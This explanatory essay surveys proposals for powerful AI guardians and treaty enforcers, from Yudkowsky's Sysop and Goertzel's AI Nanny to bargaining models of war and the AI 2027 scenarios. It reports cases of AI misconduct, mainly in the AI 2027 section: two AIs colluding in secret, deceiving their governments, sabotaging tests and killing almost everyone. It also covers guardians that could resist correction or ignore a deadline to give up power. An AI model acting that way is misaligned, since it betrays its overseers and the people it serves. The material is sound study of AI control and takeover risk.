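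He had once wanted to rule out even the smallest interference with anyone without their consent. By 2004 he was no longer sure, because doing so would remove much of human nature, including parts he valued.

Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's starting rules. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were cautious enough to fear that they might be wrong, and asked what advice they and he could give each other. Neither side would adopt the other's principles, but both might agree to consult the whole of humanity as it would be with more knowledge and reflection, since each would expect to be proved right. This could reduce conflict between cautious idealists, but someone who simply wants to rule the world would have no reason to accept it.

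The new proposal gave up a protection the Sysop had offered. Yudkowsky conceded that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after reflection, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He suggested that a "Last Judge" could review the predicted outcome beforehand and stop the AI, but not steer it.

In *Free to Optimize*, an essay from early 2009, Yudkowsky considered how a powerful AI could help people without taking over their lives. He imagined an AI that wants you to end up with at least a million dollars. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. You did nearly all the work, but in one sense your effort made no difference, because the AI would have made up any shortfall. He preferred better background rules, stable and simple enough for people to plan around. Such rules would be like gravity, which people don't pray to because they know it makes no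 exceptions.

A reader replied that the improved rules might be so complex that applying them would take intelligence. The objection is serious for peacekeeping. Any rule against violence would need something like a judge, because no simple law of nature could distinguish a stabbing from surgery.

Yudkowsky now campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a pseudonymous blog post, contrasts this with a talk he gave around 2001, in which he presented the Sysop to an audience of five. His position has changed less than it appears, since he had already written in 2004 that without a technical solution to the problem of friendly AI, the designer's intentions would be irrelevant to the outcome.

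### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, a researcher who works on human-level AI, thought that nobody would know how to build Yudkowsky's kind of AI in time. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he proposed a "mildly superhuman" machine that would protect people from themselves and their technology while they worked out how to create a good singularity. His later academic paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), presents the Nanny as one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters, a deliberate choice not to proceed.

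The magazine article gives five premises:

1. Nobody can practically halt technological progress.
2. Individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with less and less skill and money.
3. People will become less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would reliably bring about a good singularity.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

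Goertzel then listed the features such a machine would have.

| Feature | The work it does |
|---|---|
| Intelligence somewhat above the human level | Lets the Nanny outwit people who try to evade it |
| Surveillance of the whole world, online and offline | Reveals dangerous projects early |
| Control of robots, robot factories, buildings and self-driving cars | Lets it act without human police or soldiers |
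| Explicit goals, and actions chosen by calculation to serve them | Ties its behaviour to its mandate |
| A strong inhibition against changing its goals | Keeps the mandate fixed |
| A strong inhibition against rapidly changing its intelligence | Keeps it from starting an intelligence explosion itself |
| A duty to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Makes its rule temporary |
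| A duty to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity | Makes the wait bearable and removes some causes of conflict |
| A duty to prevent technologies that threaten its other goals | Stops rivals, including stronger AIs |
| A strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority would oppose if they knew of them beforehand | Takes the place of elections |
| Openness to thoughtful people who think it is misreading its goals | Gives people a way to correct it |

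The list does not explicitly ban war. The duty to end involuntary death would cover killing in war, and the Nanny might well treat any army able to resist it as a threat to its goals. The list also leaves out individual rights, which the Sysop would exist to protect, so a Nanny could persecute a minority if most people did not mind.

Goertzel himself called the idea odious. He compared it to government, which people also resent but need because of how they behave.

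### Why a safe nanny would still need alignment

An AI this powerful would have to be well aligned before anyone switched it on, so a critic can object that building a Nanny requires solving the problem it is supposed to give people time to solve. Goertzel replied that the Nanny avoids the hardest part of that problem because it would barely rewrite itself. A superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself has to preserve its goals through every rewrite, and its makers cannot foresee what it will become. He also saw no reason for the Nanny to turn selfish, since the saying that power corrupts is about human psychology.

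His reply removes one difficulty but leaves the problem of giving the machine the right initial goals. Yudkowsky's example from 2004 was an AI that learns to make people smile and then fills the solar system with tiny smiling faces. A machine that controlled the world's robots and factories could make this kind of mistake without becoming any more intelligent.

Goertzel conceded that the difficulty depends on the type of AI. He expected advanced AI to have explicit goals, like the systems he was working on, but thought the problem might be more serious for a machine modelled on the brain that its designers did not understand well. The leading systems of 2026 are closer to the second case, because they are neural networks whose aims come from training. Their makers cannot simply write in a "strong inhibition", and they have no reliable way to confirm that one will hold in situations unlike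 those in training.

Another objection came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answered that the argument applied to an AI competing with rough equals, which the Nanny would not have. But the Nanny's mandate requires it to stay stronger than everyone else for up to two centuries, so its makers would be giving it the drive for power that Omohundro feared.

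### Stopping rivals without becoming more intelligent

The Nanny has to hold its own intelligence roughly steady while preventing everyone else from building anything more intelligent. Goertzel compared it to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison may be fair while the Nanny is watching humans, but not once a hidden project succeeds. The Nanny would then face a more intelligent opponent that was free to improve itself, so it must catch every serious attempt early.

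The task would probably get harder over time. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky pointed out that more computing power lowers the skill needed to build an AI, until somebody might create one by accident. The Nanny would also have to go two centuries without a single failure. If it had a 1% chance each year of missing a dangerous project, the chance of at least one miss in 200 years would be 87%. At 0.1% a year, it would be 18%. For a 95% chance of missing none, the yearly risk could be no more than about 1 in 3,900.

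The AI Nanny could improve its chances of success by restricting powerful computers. It could also become more intelligent slowly, since its inhibition covers only rapid change. Both would help, but they would make it less like the modest caretaker Goertzel had in mind, and slow change over 200 years could produce a very different machine.

The Nanny would also have to be built before any rival AI. A reader of Goertzel's article expected several human-level AIs to appear at about the same time, some of them warlike, and said the Nanny might not be the strongest. Goertzel accepted that installing it would require either close cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party acting without permission. Cooperation would be much safer, since acting alone could provoke a preventive war.

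### Who would interpret the mandate

A written mandate always needs interpretation, and the Nanny would make the final decision about what its own mandate meant. Goertzel called this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". His partial solution was to require the Nanny to listen to thoughtful people, but the Nanny would decide who was thoughtful and whether they were right. He admitted that it might also misunderstand the instruction to be open-minded.

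Courts have a similar power over constitutions, but when judges misread one, legislators can amend it, governments can appoint new judges, and officials can refuse to carry out an outrageous ruling. The Nanny's robots would carry out its rulings, and it would have a strong inhibition against changing its goals.

The rule about majority opposition would leave the Nanny much room for interpretation. To apply it, the Nanny would have to predict what billions of people would think of an action if they knew about it, and their opinions might depend heavily on how someone described the action to them. The rule also does not settle what the Nanny should do if, after 50 years, most people wanted it gone. Staying would defy the majority, but leaving might allow the dangerous technologies it had a duty to prevent.

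The AI Nanny's builders might also give it a secret instruction to obey only them. Goertzel thought they would have good reason not to, because anyone who suspected them might capture and torture them for the password. That risk would hardly deter a government whose army protected the project. His other suggestion, an open international project, is better because outsiders could look for hidden instructions, although they would also learn how to build a rival.

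### A handover that nobody could enforce

Once the Nanny controlled the world's surveillance and robots, nobody could force it to give up power. Goertzel's design makes giving up power one of the Nanny's goals, so a well-built Nanny would do so on time. The 200-year limit offers no protection against a Nanny with the wrong goals, because it could ignore the date.

The handover would be awkward even for a well-built Nanny, which must cede control to a more intelligent AI but would spend up to 200 years preventing people from building one without its approval. The Nanny would probably choose its own successor, so power would pass to another machine instead of returning to people.

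Goertzel suggested that people could launch the Nanny again if nobody had worked out how to create a good singularity by the deadline. If they worked it out after 20 years, he thought they would have to wait another 180, although his list requires a handover only *within* 200 years. He answered only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody would discover a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

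The word "nanny" makes the arrangement sound safer than it is, because a human nanny has employers who can dismiss her, while the AI Nanny would be accountable to nobody. The 2012 paper also allows for a Nanny that prevents the singularity forever, which conflicts with the fifth premise of the magazine article.

### Caplan on lasting totalitarianism

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered how a tyranny might become permanent. The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century killed tens of millions of people, but none remained at its most severe for very long. Nazi Germany lost the Second World War. The Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less committed to the original system. Caplan regarded succession as one of the main weaknesses of totalitarian rule. Another was the existence of freer and richer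 countries, which gave subjects and rulers reason to doubt the official ideology.

A world government would remove the second weakness, and Bostrom had given a similar warning about a bad singleton. Caplan thought technology might remove the first, for instance by extending a dictator's life or letting a regime screen people for obedient personalities. He put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5%. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never fell, and rose to 25% if it fell to one. These figures are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he thought political division protected against this outcome.

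Caplan was writing about human rulers, and neither Yudkowsky nor Goertzel wanted a tyranny. But their guardians would remove both weaknesses Caplan described, because a machine that ruled the whole world would have no foreign rivals and would not die and leave power to a less committed successor.

### How AI could preserve a regime's aims

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how this could work in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). By "lock-in" they mean that some feature of the world, such as the values of those in power, becomes fixed for a very long time. Human institutions drift because people die, forget and reinterpret what their founders wanted. AI that could do everything people do would allow a regime to avoid each of these problems:

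1. **Store the aims exactly.** Digital files can last indefinitely if the regime keeps many copies and uses error correction to repair damage. The aims need not be a list of rules. The regime could store an entire AI, or a detailed emulation of a human brain, that understands and shares them.
2. **Interpret them consistently.** When an unforeseen question arises, the regime can start a fresh copy of the stored mind and ask it. This is rather like being able to consult a constitution's authors centuries later, with their views unchanged.
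3. **Keep the staff loyal.** AI systems do the work of officials, soldiers and police. Other systems test them regularly and reset any whose aims have drifted.
4. **Prevent overthrow.** If the regime already controls most economic and military power, it can stop rebels before they become a threat. It can spread copies of itself widely enough to survive natural disasters.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They claim only that this is technically possible, not that it is likely. They also assume that people can align AI well enough to make the institution work, since a regime with unreliable AI could lose control of the AI systems meant to preserve it.

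The same method could preserve good aims, such as a bill of rights or a duty to give up power on a certain date, so it supports Goertzel's hope that a Nanny might keep to its mandate for 200 years. But it would preserve the founders' mistakes equally well. Yudkowsky had imagined that many Americans of 1800, if shown the America of 2000, would be horrified by what had happened since the abolition of slavery. A guardian that locked in the majority values of 1800 might have kept slavery forever.

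### Bostrom's case for strong global policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that the world might need a powerful guardian. He compared technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom argued that humanity has avoided drawing one mainly by luck, since nobody can un-invent a technology.

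His best-known example is "easy nukes". A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Physicists could not have known this before doing the relevant research. If anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a few people out of billions would have used one, and cities could not have survived.

Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world changes in important ways. Today, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. People also have such varied motives that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. This resembles Goertzel's second and third premises, but Bostrom separates the danger from individuals from the danger from states. Easy nukes would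 require very effective policing within every country, while a weapon that made a surprise attack safe for the attacker would require a power that could restrain governments.

To show how far such policing might have to go, Bostrom described a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings, and human officers respond when it detects something suspicious. He argued that in a sufficiently vulnerable world, going without such a system could be worse than having it, but he did not recommend introducing it now and recognised that it could make tyranny easier.

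Caplan and Bostrom could both be right, because political division limits what a bad government can do and also makes a dangerous technology harder to stop. Extinction would be as permanent as lock-in, so permanence alone does not decide the question in Caplan's favour. Much depends on whether a black ball is coming and how soon, and nobody can reliably estimate either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, bringing new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies. The need for a guardian and the means to abuse one might then arrive together, with little time to design the guardian carefully.

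Bostrom's argument also supports something much more limited than the Sysop or the Nanny. Stopping people from making a particular weapon requires close control of certain materials, laboratories or computers, but not a single machine that runs the world's factories or controls all its matter. Governments could divide the work among several institutions and keep the power to change the rules, as they might with an AI that enforced a treaty they had written. But limited policing covers only the dangers somebody has foreseen, and the physicists in Bostrom's example would not have known about easy nukes until they discovered them.

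## An AI that enforces treaties between rival states

An AI that enforced a treaty would have a narrower job than the Sysop or the AI Nanny, because rival governments would write its rules. The case for building one rests on the theory that rivals often go to war because nobody can hold them to a deal they would both prefer to fighting.

### Why states fight when both would gain from a deal

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would gain by dividing it beforehand in the proportions they expect the war to produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might fail to do this. They may have private information about their own strength and determination and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to honouring the deal later.

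Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 1 unit of wealth in each of 11 periods. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of that wealth and give the rest to the winner. If the states are evenly matched, each can expect half of 0.8, or 0.4 per period, from fighting. Both would be better off with any split that gave each more than 0.4.

Private information can prevent rival states from finding a settlement that both prefer to war. If each state thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects a war to yield 0.56 of the disputed territory's value after losses. Those expectations add up to 1.12 times its value, so no split can satisfy both. The states could compare their forces, but a weak state gains by exaggerating its strength. A strong one might have to reveal a secret weapon to prove that it has one, which would help its rival prepare a defence.

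Commitment problems can cause a war even when both sides have complete information. Suppose that after the first period one state will be strong enough to be certain of winning. It could then get 0.8 per period by fighting, so it would reject any settlement that left the declining state with more than 0.2.

| Outcome | Declining state's total | Rising state's total |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 11 × 0.4 = 4.4 | 4.4 |
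| Peace with no enforcer | At most 1 + (10 × 0.2) = 3.0 | At least 8.0 |
| Enforced split of 0.45 and 0.55 | 4.95 | 6.05 |

The declining state fights because it can expect 4.4 from a war and at most 3.0 from peace, even if its rival lets it have the whole territory for the first period. Both states would do better under the enforced split. The rising state would be willing to promise to respect that split, but the declining state can foresee that its rival, once strong, would gain 0.25 per period by breaking the promise. The rising state therefore has its own reason to want an enforcer, since it will have to fight now if it can't bind itself.

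Robert Powell stressed that the danger comes from large and rapid shifts in power. If the rising state's chance of winning grew from 50% to only 80%, the declining state could get up to 0.36 in each later period, and up to 4.6 across all periods, so it would choose peace. It would also choose peace if its rival's chance of winning rose to 100% in equal steps over the ten later periods, because at each step the rival could still offer it enough to make waiting worthwhile.

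AI could produce the most dangerous kind of shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state has a superintelligence.

An enforcer could prevent this without being invincible. In the example, the rising state gets 0.55 per period by keeping the agreement and 0.8 from a war it is certain to win. If the enforcer helped the victim enough to cut the rising state's chance of winning below about 69%, the rising state would do better by keeping the agreement than by going to war.

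### What an AI might add

States that sign an arms-control agreement have no outside authority to make them comply. As *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains, they generally rely on reciprocity, with each side keeping to the limits as long as the other does. Reciprocity fails in the example because the rising state soon has nothing to fear from the declining state's response.

Inspection is the part of arms control that an AI could most obviously improve. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses the case to introduce the lessons of sixty years of inspections. Inspectors learn much more inside a factory than at its gate, but governments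 resist letting foreigners in because access that improves monitoring also makes spying easier, a problem discussed in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021).

An AI inspector could examine a factory's designs and records and report only whether the state was keeping the agreement. The states could then erase everything else it had learned, which they can't do with a human inspector. The same method might reduce the problem of private information, because an AI that had seen both arsenals could tell each side its chances in a war without revealing any weapon.

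An AI could also inspect continuously. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, as Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*. The number mattered because seismic instruments could not reliably distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The treaty the two countries signed that summer left underground tests legal. Constant monitoring that revealed only whether a nuclear test had taken place might have made the number of visits unimportant. It would not have helped if either government had secretly wanted to keep testing underground.

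Enforcement would be the biggest change. Within a country, people can rely on contracts because courts and police enforce them. States have occasionally created such an authority over themselves, as the American states did when they formed a federal government, but rival great powers have never trusted a world body with enough force to bind them. Supporters of an AI enforcer think it might earn this trust because its makers could tie it to fixed rules, which it would keep applying after every government that signed the treaty had left office. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly suggests that AI agents could act as commitment devices, carrying out promises whose conditions are too complicated for an ordinary contract.

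AIs might negotiate the treaty as well as enforce it. They could examine each other's inner workings, train a joint successor, or place a model in shared custody so that neither side could alter it alone. They could settle a dispute over something indivisible, such as a holy city, by drawing lots with odds that reflected each side's strength. Human governments could draw lots today, but the loser would have little reason to accept the result.

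Supporters expect leaders to become more willing to accept such deals as their armies and economies come to depend on AI. A president who already trusts an AI to run the country's air defences may also trust its advice about a treaty. Leaders could plausibly come to agree in this way, but their trust might not be justified.

### Shulman on the nuclear comparison

Carl Shulman was one of the first to study arms control for an intelligence explosion in detail. Some writers had called for regulation to slow AI down. Others had replied, much like Vinge, that competition between countries would defeat regulation, as it had defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) examines how AI differs from nuclear weapons. In a follow-up, Shulman and Stuart Armstrong (2011) conclude that states have more to gain from controlling AI than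 from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate.

States have more to gain from limiting AI than from limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, because one more nuclear power changes little for countries that deterrence already protects. An AI capable of an intelligence explosion would put every country at risk, either from an accident or from the military dominance of its owner.

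An agreement on AI research is harder to verify than one on nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large, specialised equipment. Shulman and Armstrong thought that AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout every member state. The task looks somewhat easier now that the most advanced systems require enormous data centres, though better software could reduce that requirement.

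Punishment might also come too late. Other states can impose sanctions on a country they catch breaking a nuclear agreement, but a country that had secretly started an intelligence explosion might already be strong enough to ignore them. A treaty on AI therefore has to stop a violation before it succeeds, which makes constant monitoring much more valuable than it was for missiles.

Shulman and Armstrong also describe a mathematical model of a race in which going faster makes an accident more likely. The risk depends on the number of competitors, how much luck affects their development times, how much speed they gain by accepting danger, and how strongly they want to develop safe AI first. A treaty could reduce the risk by changing any of these, for instance by merging several projects into one.

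They suggest that early AI systems might eventually solve the enforcement problem. If these systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use them to enforce safety rules and take the later steps slowly. But the winners of the race would control this enforcer, and they would have it only once they no longer needed anyone's consent. Other states might go to war before then to prevent this.

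### A treaty to bind the AI

*Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Draper, 2020) starts with the treaty and addresses the AI later. The proposal is part of a series of papers that John Draper has written with Elias Carayannis and others. Under the treaty, states would formally give up declaring war and seek to end existing conflicts, including civil wars and unresolved ones such as Korea's. The treaty is also meant to prevent a pre-emptive attack on a country close to building a superintelligence, and to restrain the superintelligence once it exists. A later version adds a convention on cyberweapons and AI.

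Draper distinguishes between a war that a state wages using a superintelligence and a war that a superintelligence wages for itself, and warns that one could turn into the other. He concedes that his treaty cannot deal with armed groups that are not states.

He hopes that governments will be most willing to sign after a breakthrough in nuclear fusion, which he expected between about 2025 and 2035. His model is the Baruch Plan of 1946, when the arrival of atomic energy briefly made international control seem possible. The precedent is discouraging because the plan failed even though only one country had the bomb and memories of the destruction of the Second World War were still fresh.

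The larger difficulty is that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to attack. The United Nations Charter has required members to refrain from force since 1945, but Draper cites a count of 63 conflicts since 1946 that each killed more than 25,000 people. His treaty could still help by settling old disputes before AI raised the stakes. It might even influence a superintelligence trained to respect international law, but a misaligned one would have no reason to follow the treaty.

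### Speed, tampering and defiance

Diplomacy is slow. According to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed text for an international ban on superintelligence, the START agreement of 1991 followed nine years of intermittent negotiation between the United States and the Soviet Union. If AI research were ten times faster than today, nine years of talks would span 90 years of progress at the current pace. A state that expected to be stronger next month would gain by delaying negotiations, and its rival would gain by attacking before then.

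AIs could negotiate much faster than diplomats, and the prospect of a terrible war would pressure governments to settle. But higher stakes also make it more frightening to trust a rival, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger. Faster talks also would not shorten the time it takes to install inspection equipment in every large data centre.

Each side would also have to trust a system that the other could have tampered with. If American engineers trained the enforcer, China would worry that it contained secret instructions, while joint training would give both countries a chance to insert them. Examining a model's internal numbers does not reliably show how it will behave in an unfamiliar crisis. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds that current methods sometimes fail to make AI systems follow written principles, such as respect for other countries' sovereignty. It also describes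 unsolved technical problems in proving to another country that a system follows such principles.

The states do not have to trust the enforcer completely. In the example, suppose the declining state accepts 0.45 per period but will get nothing after the first period if the enforcer secretly serves its rival. Accepting beats war only if the declining state is at least 88% confident that the enforcer is honest. If the rising state offers 0.55 and keeps 0.45, the required confidence drops to 70%, and the rising state still does better than it would by fighting. A strong state could therefore, within limits, persuade a suspicious one to take the risk by offering it a larger share.

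An AI able to deter several great powers at once would need powerful weapons, or control over theirs, and might then be able to defy them. The signatories could keep an off switch that worked only if they all agreed to use it. No state could then escape its obligations by shutting the AI down alone, and together they could correct a mistake. But a state that benefited from the mistake could refuse to agree. If a majority could shut the AI down, it could do so and then attack the other states. Without a switch, the AI could end up ruling all the signatories permanently.

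A technology that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that AI commitments could enable extortion and brinkmanship and leave no way out of a dangerous situation. A government could, for instance, instruct an AI to launch an attack unless a neighbour gave up territory, then make the instruction irreversible. To guard against such threats, an AI enforcer would have to be in place before they were made or be able to cancel them.

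Even a treaty that worked perfectly might be unjust. Its terms would reflect the balance of power when it was signed, so countries without advanced AI might get very little. If the AIs served the leaders personally, the leaders could agree to protect each other's rule against their own citizens.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) questions whether a treaty against building superintelligence would need a powerful enforcer. It argues that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous for everyone that a state with even limited trust that others were not building it would not want to build it either. If so, inspection would matter far more than force. The paper contrasts its view with an article by Yudkowsky, who wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

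That conclusion depends on whether leaders expect to control their AI. If they all think even the winner would lose control, they want the same thing and mainly need reassurance. A leader who expects his AI to obey him still wants to win, so the commitment problem returns. States without an enforcer might then rely on threats to sabotage each other's projects.

### Could people make peace with an AI?

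The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI systems. He considers AIs that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as people. Much stronger systems would have little need to bargain.

Goldstein thinks the usual causes of war would be especially severe in this case. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and nobody has fought such a war, so the two sides could easily disagree about who would win. They might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

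The commitment problem would be severe because AI systems would keep gaining power, sometimes suddenly, as they acquired more data and compute or improved themselves. Humanity would be in the position of the declining state. An AI that offered people a generous settlement today would struggle to guarantee that it would honor the terms once it was much stronger. People would also have trouble making credible promises, since a government that granted an AI rights could later retrain or delete it.

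Goldstein also argues that an AI and its human enemies might be unable to agree on limits to a war, even if both sides wanted them. Human enemies often limit their wars by observing obvious boundaries, such as a river, a border or the line between soldiers and civilians. These "focal points" work because each side expects the other to recognise them and has something similar to lose. An AI might have no cities, civilians or territory to lose.

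AI systems could fight a war of this kind without a state of their own. They might begin with strikes, then pool money and set up forces to protect themselves. They might also fight a civil war inside a weak country.

His remedies are to measure AI capabilities better, limit how fast they grow, design AIs that interpret information as people do, and give them a stake in peace. That stake could be territory of their own, citizenship in existing countries or a democratic AI state. Limiting growth would address the power shift most directly, but governments would first have to solve the same problem among themselves. Territory would give AIs something to lose, but it would also give hostile ones a base.

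Goldstein's argument implies that states that built a treaty enforcer would have to bargain with it if its aims differed from theirs, and that their position would weaken whenever it became more capable. Fixing its abilities at the start would prevent that shift, but the enforcer might then fall behind the national systems it was supposed to restrain.

### The treaties in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI treaty in more detail than any of these proposals. It is a fictional history of a race between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. In both endings, the United States and China make peace by handing enforcement to a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. The story runs somewhat faster than Kokotajlo and colleagues expected. Their median dates for human-level AI, given in a footnote, ranged from 2028 to 2035.

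In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues despite evidence that its AI is misaligned. By 2028 its Agent-5 and the Chinese DeepCent-2 are both superhuman and secretly pursue their own aims. They agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America, and both countries hand more and more of their armed forces to AI.

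In 2029, after the build-up has frightened everyone, the AIs propose that both countries replace their systems with Consensus-1, which is supposed to be designed to help America and China flourish. International monitors watch as both countries replace their chips. But Consensus-1 embodies a compromise between the two misaligned AIs, which also aimed to avoid fighting each other. It waits until resistance is hopeless, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

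In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts down a deceptive model, rebuilds its systems so that researchers can read their reasoning, and eventually produces Safer-4, which is aligned with the Americans who control it. China doesn't take the same precautions. At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats say that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine it. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to run tests that Safer-4 designed, using older Chinese models. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans point out that it may have sabotaged the tests, since it has been running security at the data centres.

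DeepCent-2 then secretly approaches Safer-4 and offers to betray China. The two AIs secretly agree to divide the resources of space according to their strength, with most going to Safer-4 and its American partners. They also write a public decoy treaty that gives both governments nearly everything they want. Consensus-1 will enforce both agreements. Safer-4 reports all this accurately to the White House, while Beijing learns only about the decoy.

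| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| American AI | Misaligned | Aligned with its American controllers |
| Chinese AI | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Bargain that Consensus-1 enforces | The two AIs' secret compromise | A secret division between the American side and DeepCent-2 |
| Result for China | Almost everyone dies | An AI-assisted coup overthrows the government in 2030 |
| Result for the United States | Almost everyone dies | It effectively controls a new world government |

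Consensus-1 solves the commitment problem in both endings. Neither AI trusts the other, so they design chips that can run only Consensus-1, the treaty's enforcer, and install them in both countries at the same pace. Once most of the chips in each country run Consensus-1, a government that broke the treaty would have to fight its own infrastructure as well as its rival's, so the AIs don't have to find every hidden computer.

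The dangerous time is while the chips are being replaced. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider a country that defects when 30% of them have been replaced. It would be fighting with 70% of its own systems against the other 30% and all of its rival's. If the two countries were equal, the defector would be outnumbered almost two to one. But in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has had five times as much compute as DeepCent. If strength depended only on the number of chips, the United States could defect and still have the advantage until 40% of the chips had been replaced, so China would be relying on an American promise until then.

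The treaty fails any country whose AI negotiator is misaligned, which means both countries in the race ending and China in the slowdown ending. Neither ending shows the case supporters of an AI enforcer have in mind, where both AIs serve their governments faithfully. Kokotajlo and colleagues think such a treaty is achievable, because anyone who could align a superintelligence with a company's written principles could also align it with a treaty. Each government would still need convincing evidence that both AIs were aligned, and the summit broke down over this issue.

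The scenario exposes a weakness in the idea that humans can leave the details of a deal to their AIs. Inspections in the story confirm that both countries have installed the agreed chips, but nobody independent of the AIs can confirm what goals the agreed system has. The scenario isn't evidence that events will go this way, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say much of it is guesswork.

The slowdown ending also leaves open who benefits from an aligned AI. Safer-4 answers to a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee could plausibly either give up its power or keep it.

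### A pause before any enforcer

Governments could sign a treaty to limit the power shift by slowing AI development, long before anyone had built a trustworthy enforcer. In the example, if neither state became stronger after the first period, the state that would otherwise have declined would have no reason to fight, and nobody would need to guarantee the later split.

Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced development. It set out what a credible pause would require:

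- Several well-resourced developers at or near the leading edge, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each can verify that the others have stopped, and that nobody is using the pause to get ahead in secret.
- The agreement specifies what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if others near the leading edge verifiably did the same. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic argues that this would mostly change who was in the lead. The position is reasonable for a company that fears less careful rivals, though it also lets every company wait for the others. The commitment is also weak, because Anthropic says only what it expects to do, and nobody could hold it to that.

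One of the more far-reaching proposals would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limited the size of AI training runs and banned dangerous research, while leaving people free to use existing AI. The coalition would measure a training run by its total number of calculations, which inspectors can check more easily than how capable or dangerous the finished system is.

*AI 2027* compares several ways to verify an agreement. The simplest is to turn the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but this would be extremely expensive. Devices attached to the chips could report what the chips were doing, so that permitted work could continue. Each country would want to help design the devices and check them regularly for tampering. Spies and satellites could look for secret training runs, and governments might use better lie detectors to question each other's officials, if politicians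 agreed to it.

None of these methods would find every hidden data centre. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a secret cluster with 5% of a country's former compute could do research about 5% as fast, so a short pause could work despite some cheating. A long pause would increasingly favour whichever country was better at hiding computers. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* predicts that private developers will find it harder to stay hidden as government surveillance improves, but a government that wanted to cheat would control much of that surveillance.

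Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, arguing that governments should not attempt AI arms control. They point out that the United States, China and others are investing so heavily because AI could greatly increase a state's power. That potential gain also makes cheating tempting, so a country that complied with a badly verified treaty could lose power relative to rivals that cheated. But without any treaty, the country that falls behind in AI will lose relative power anyway.

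In *AI 2027*, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause in December 2027. Engineers on both sides have already been working on ways to verify one, but the governments do nothing because neither wants to look like it is giving in and neither is convinced the equipment would catch the other cheating.

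## Tests and incidents that bear on trusting an AI to keep the peace

No AI has enforced a peace between states, so the evidence on whether one could be trusted to do it is indirect. It comes from AI systems that mediated political arguments, led imaginary nuclear powers, escaped from a hacking test or worked with other AIs.

### Mediation

The best-tested AI mediator is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine". Tessler, Bakker and colleagues named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). The system is a "caucus mediator", which collects each party's views in private before it proposes anything.

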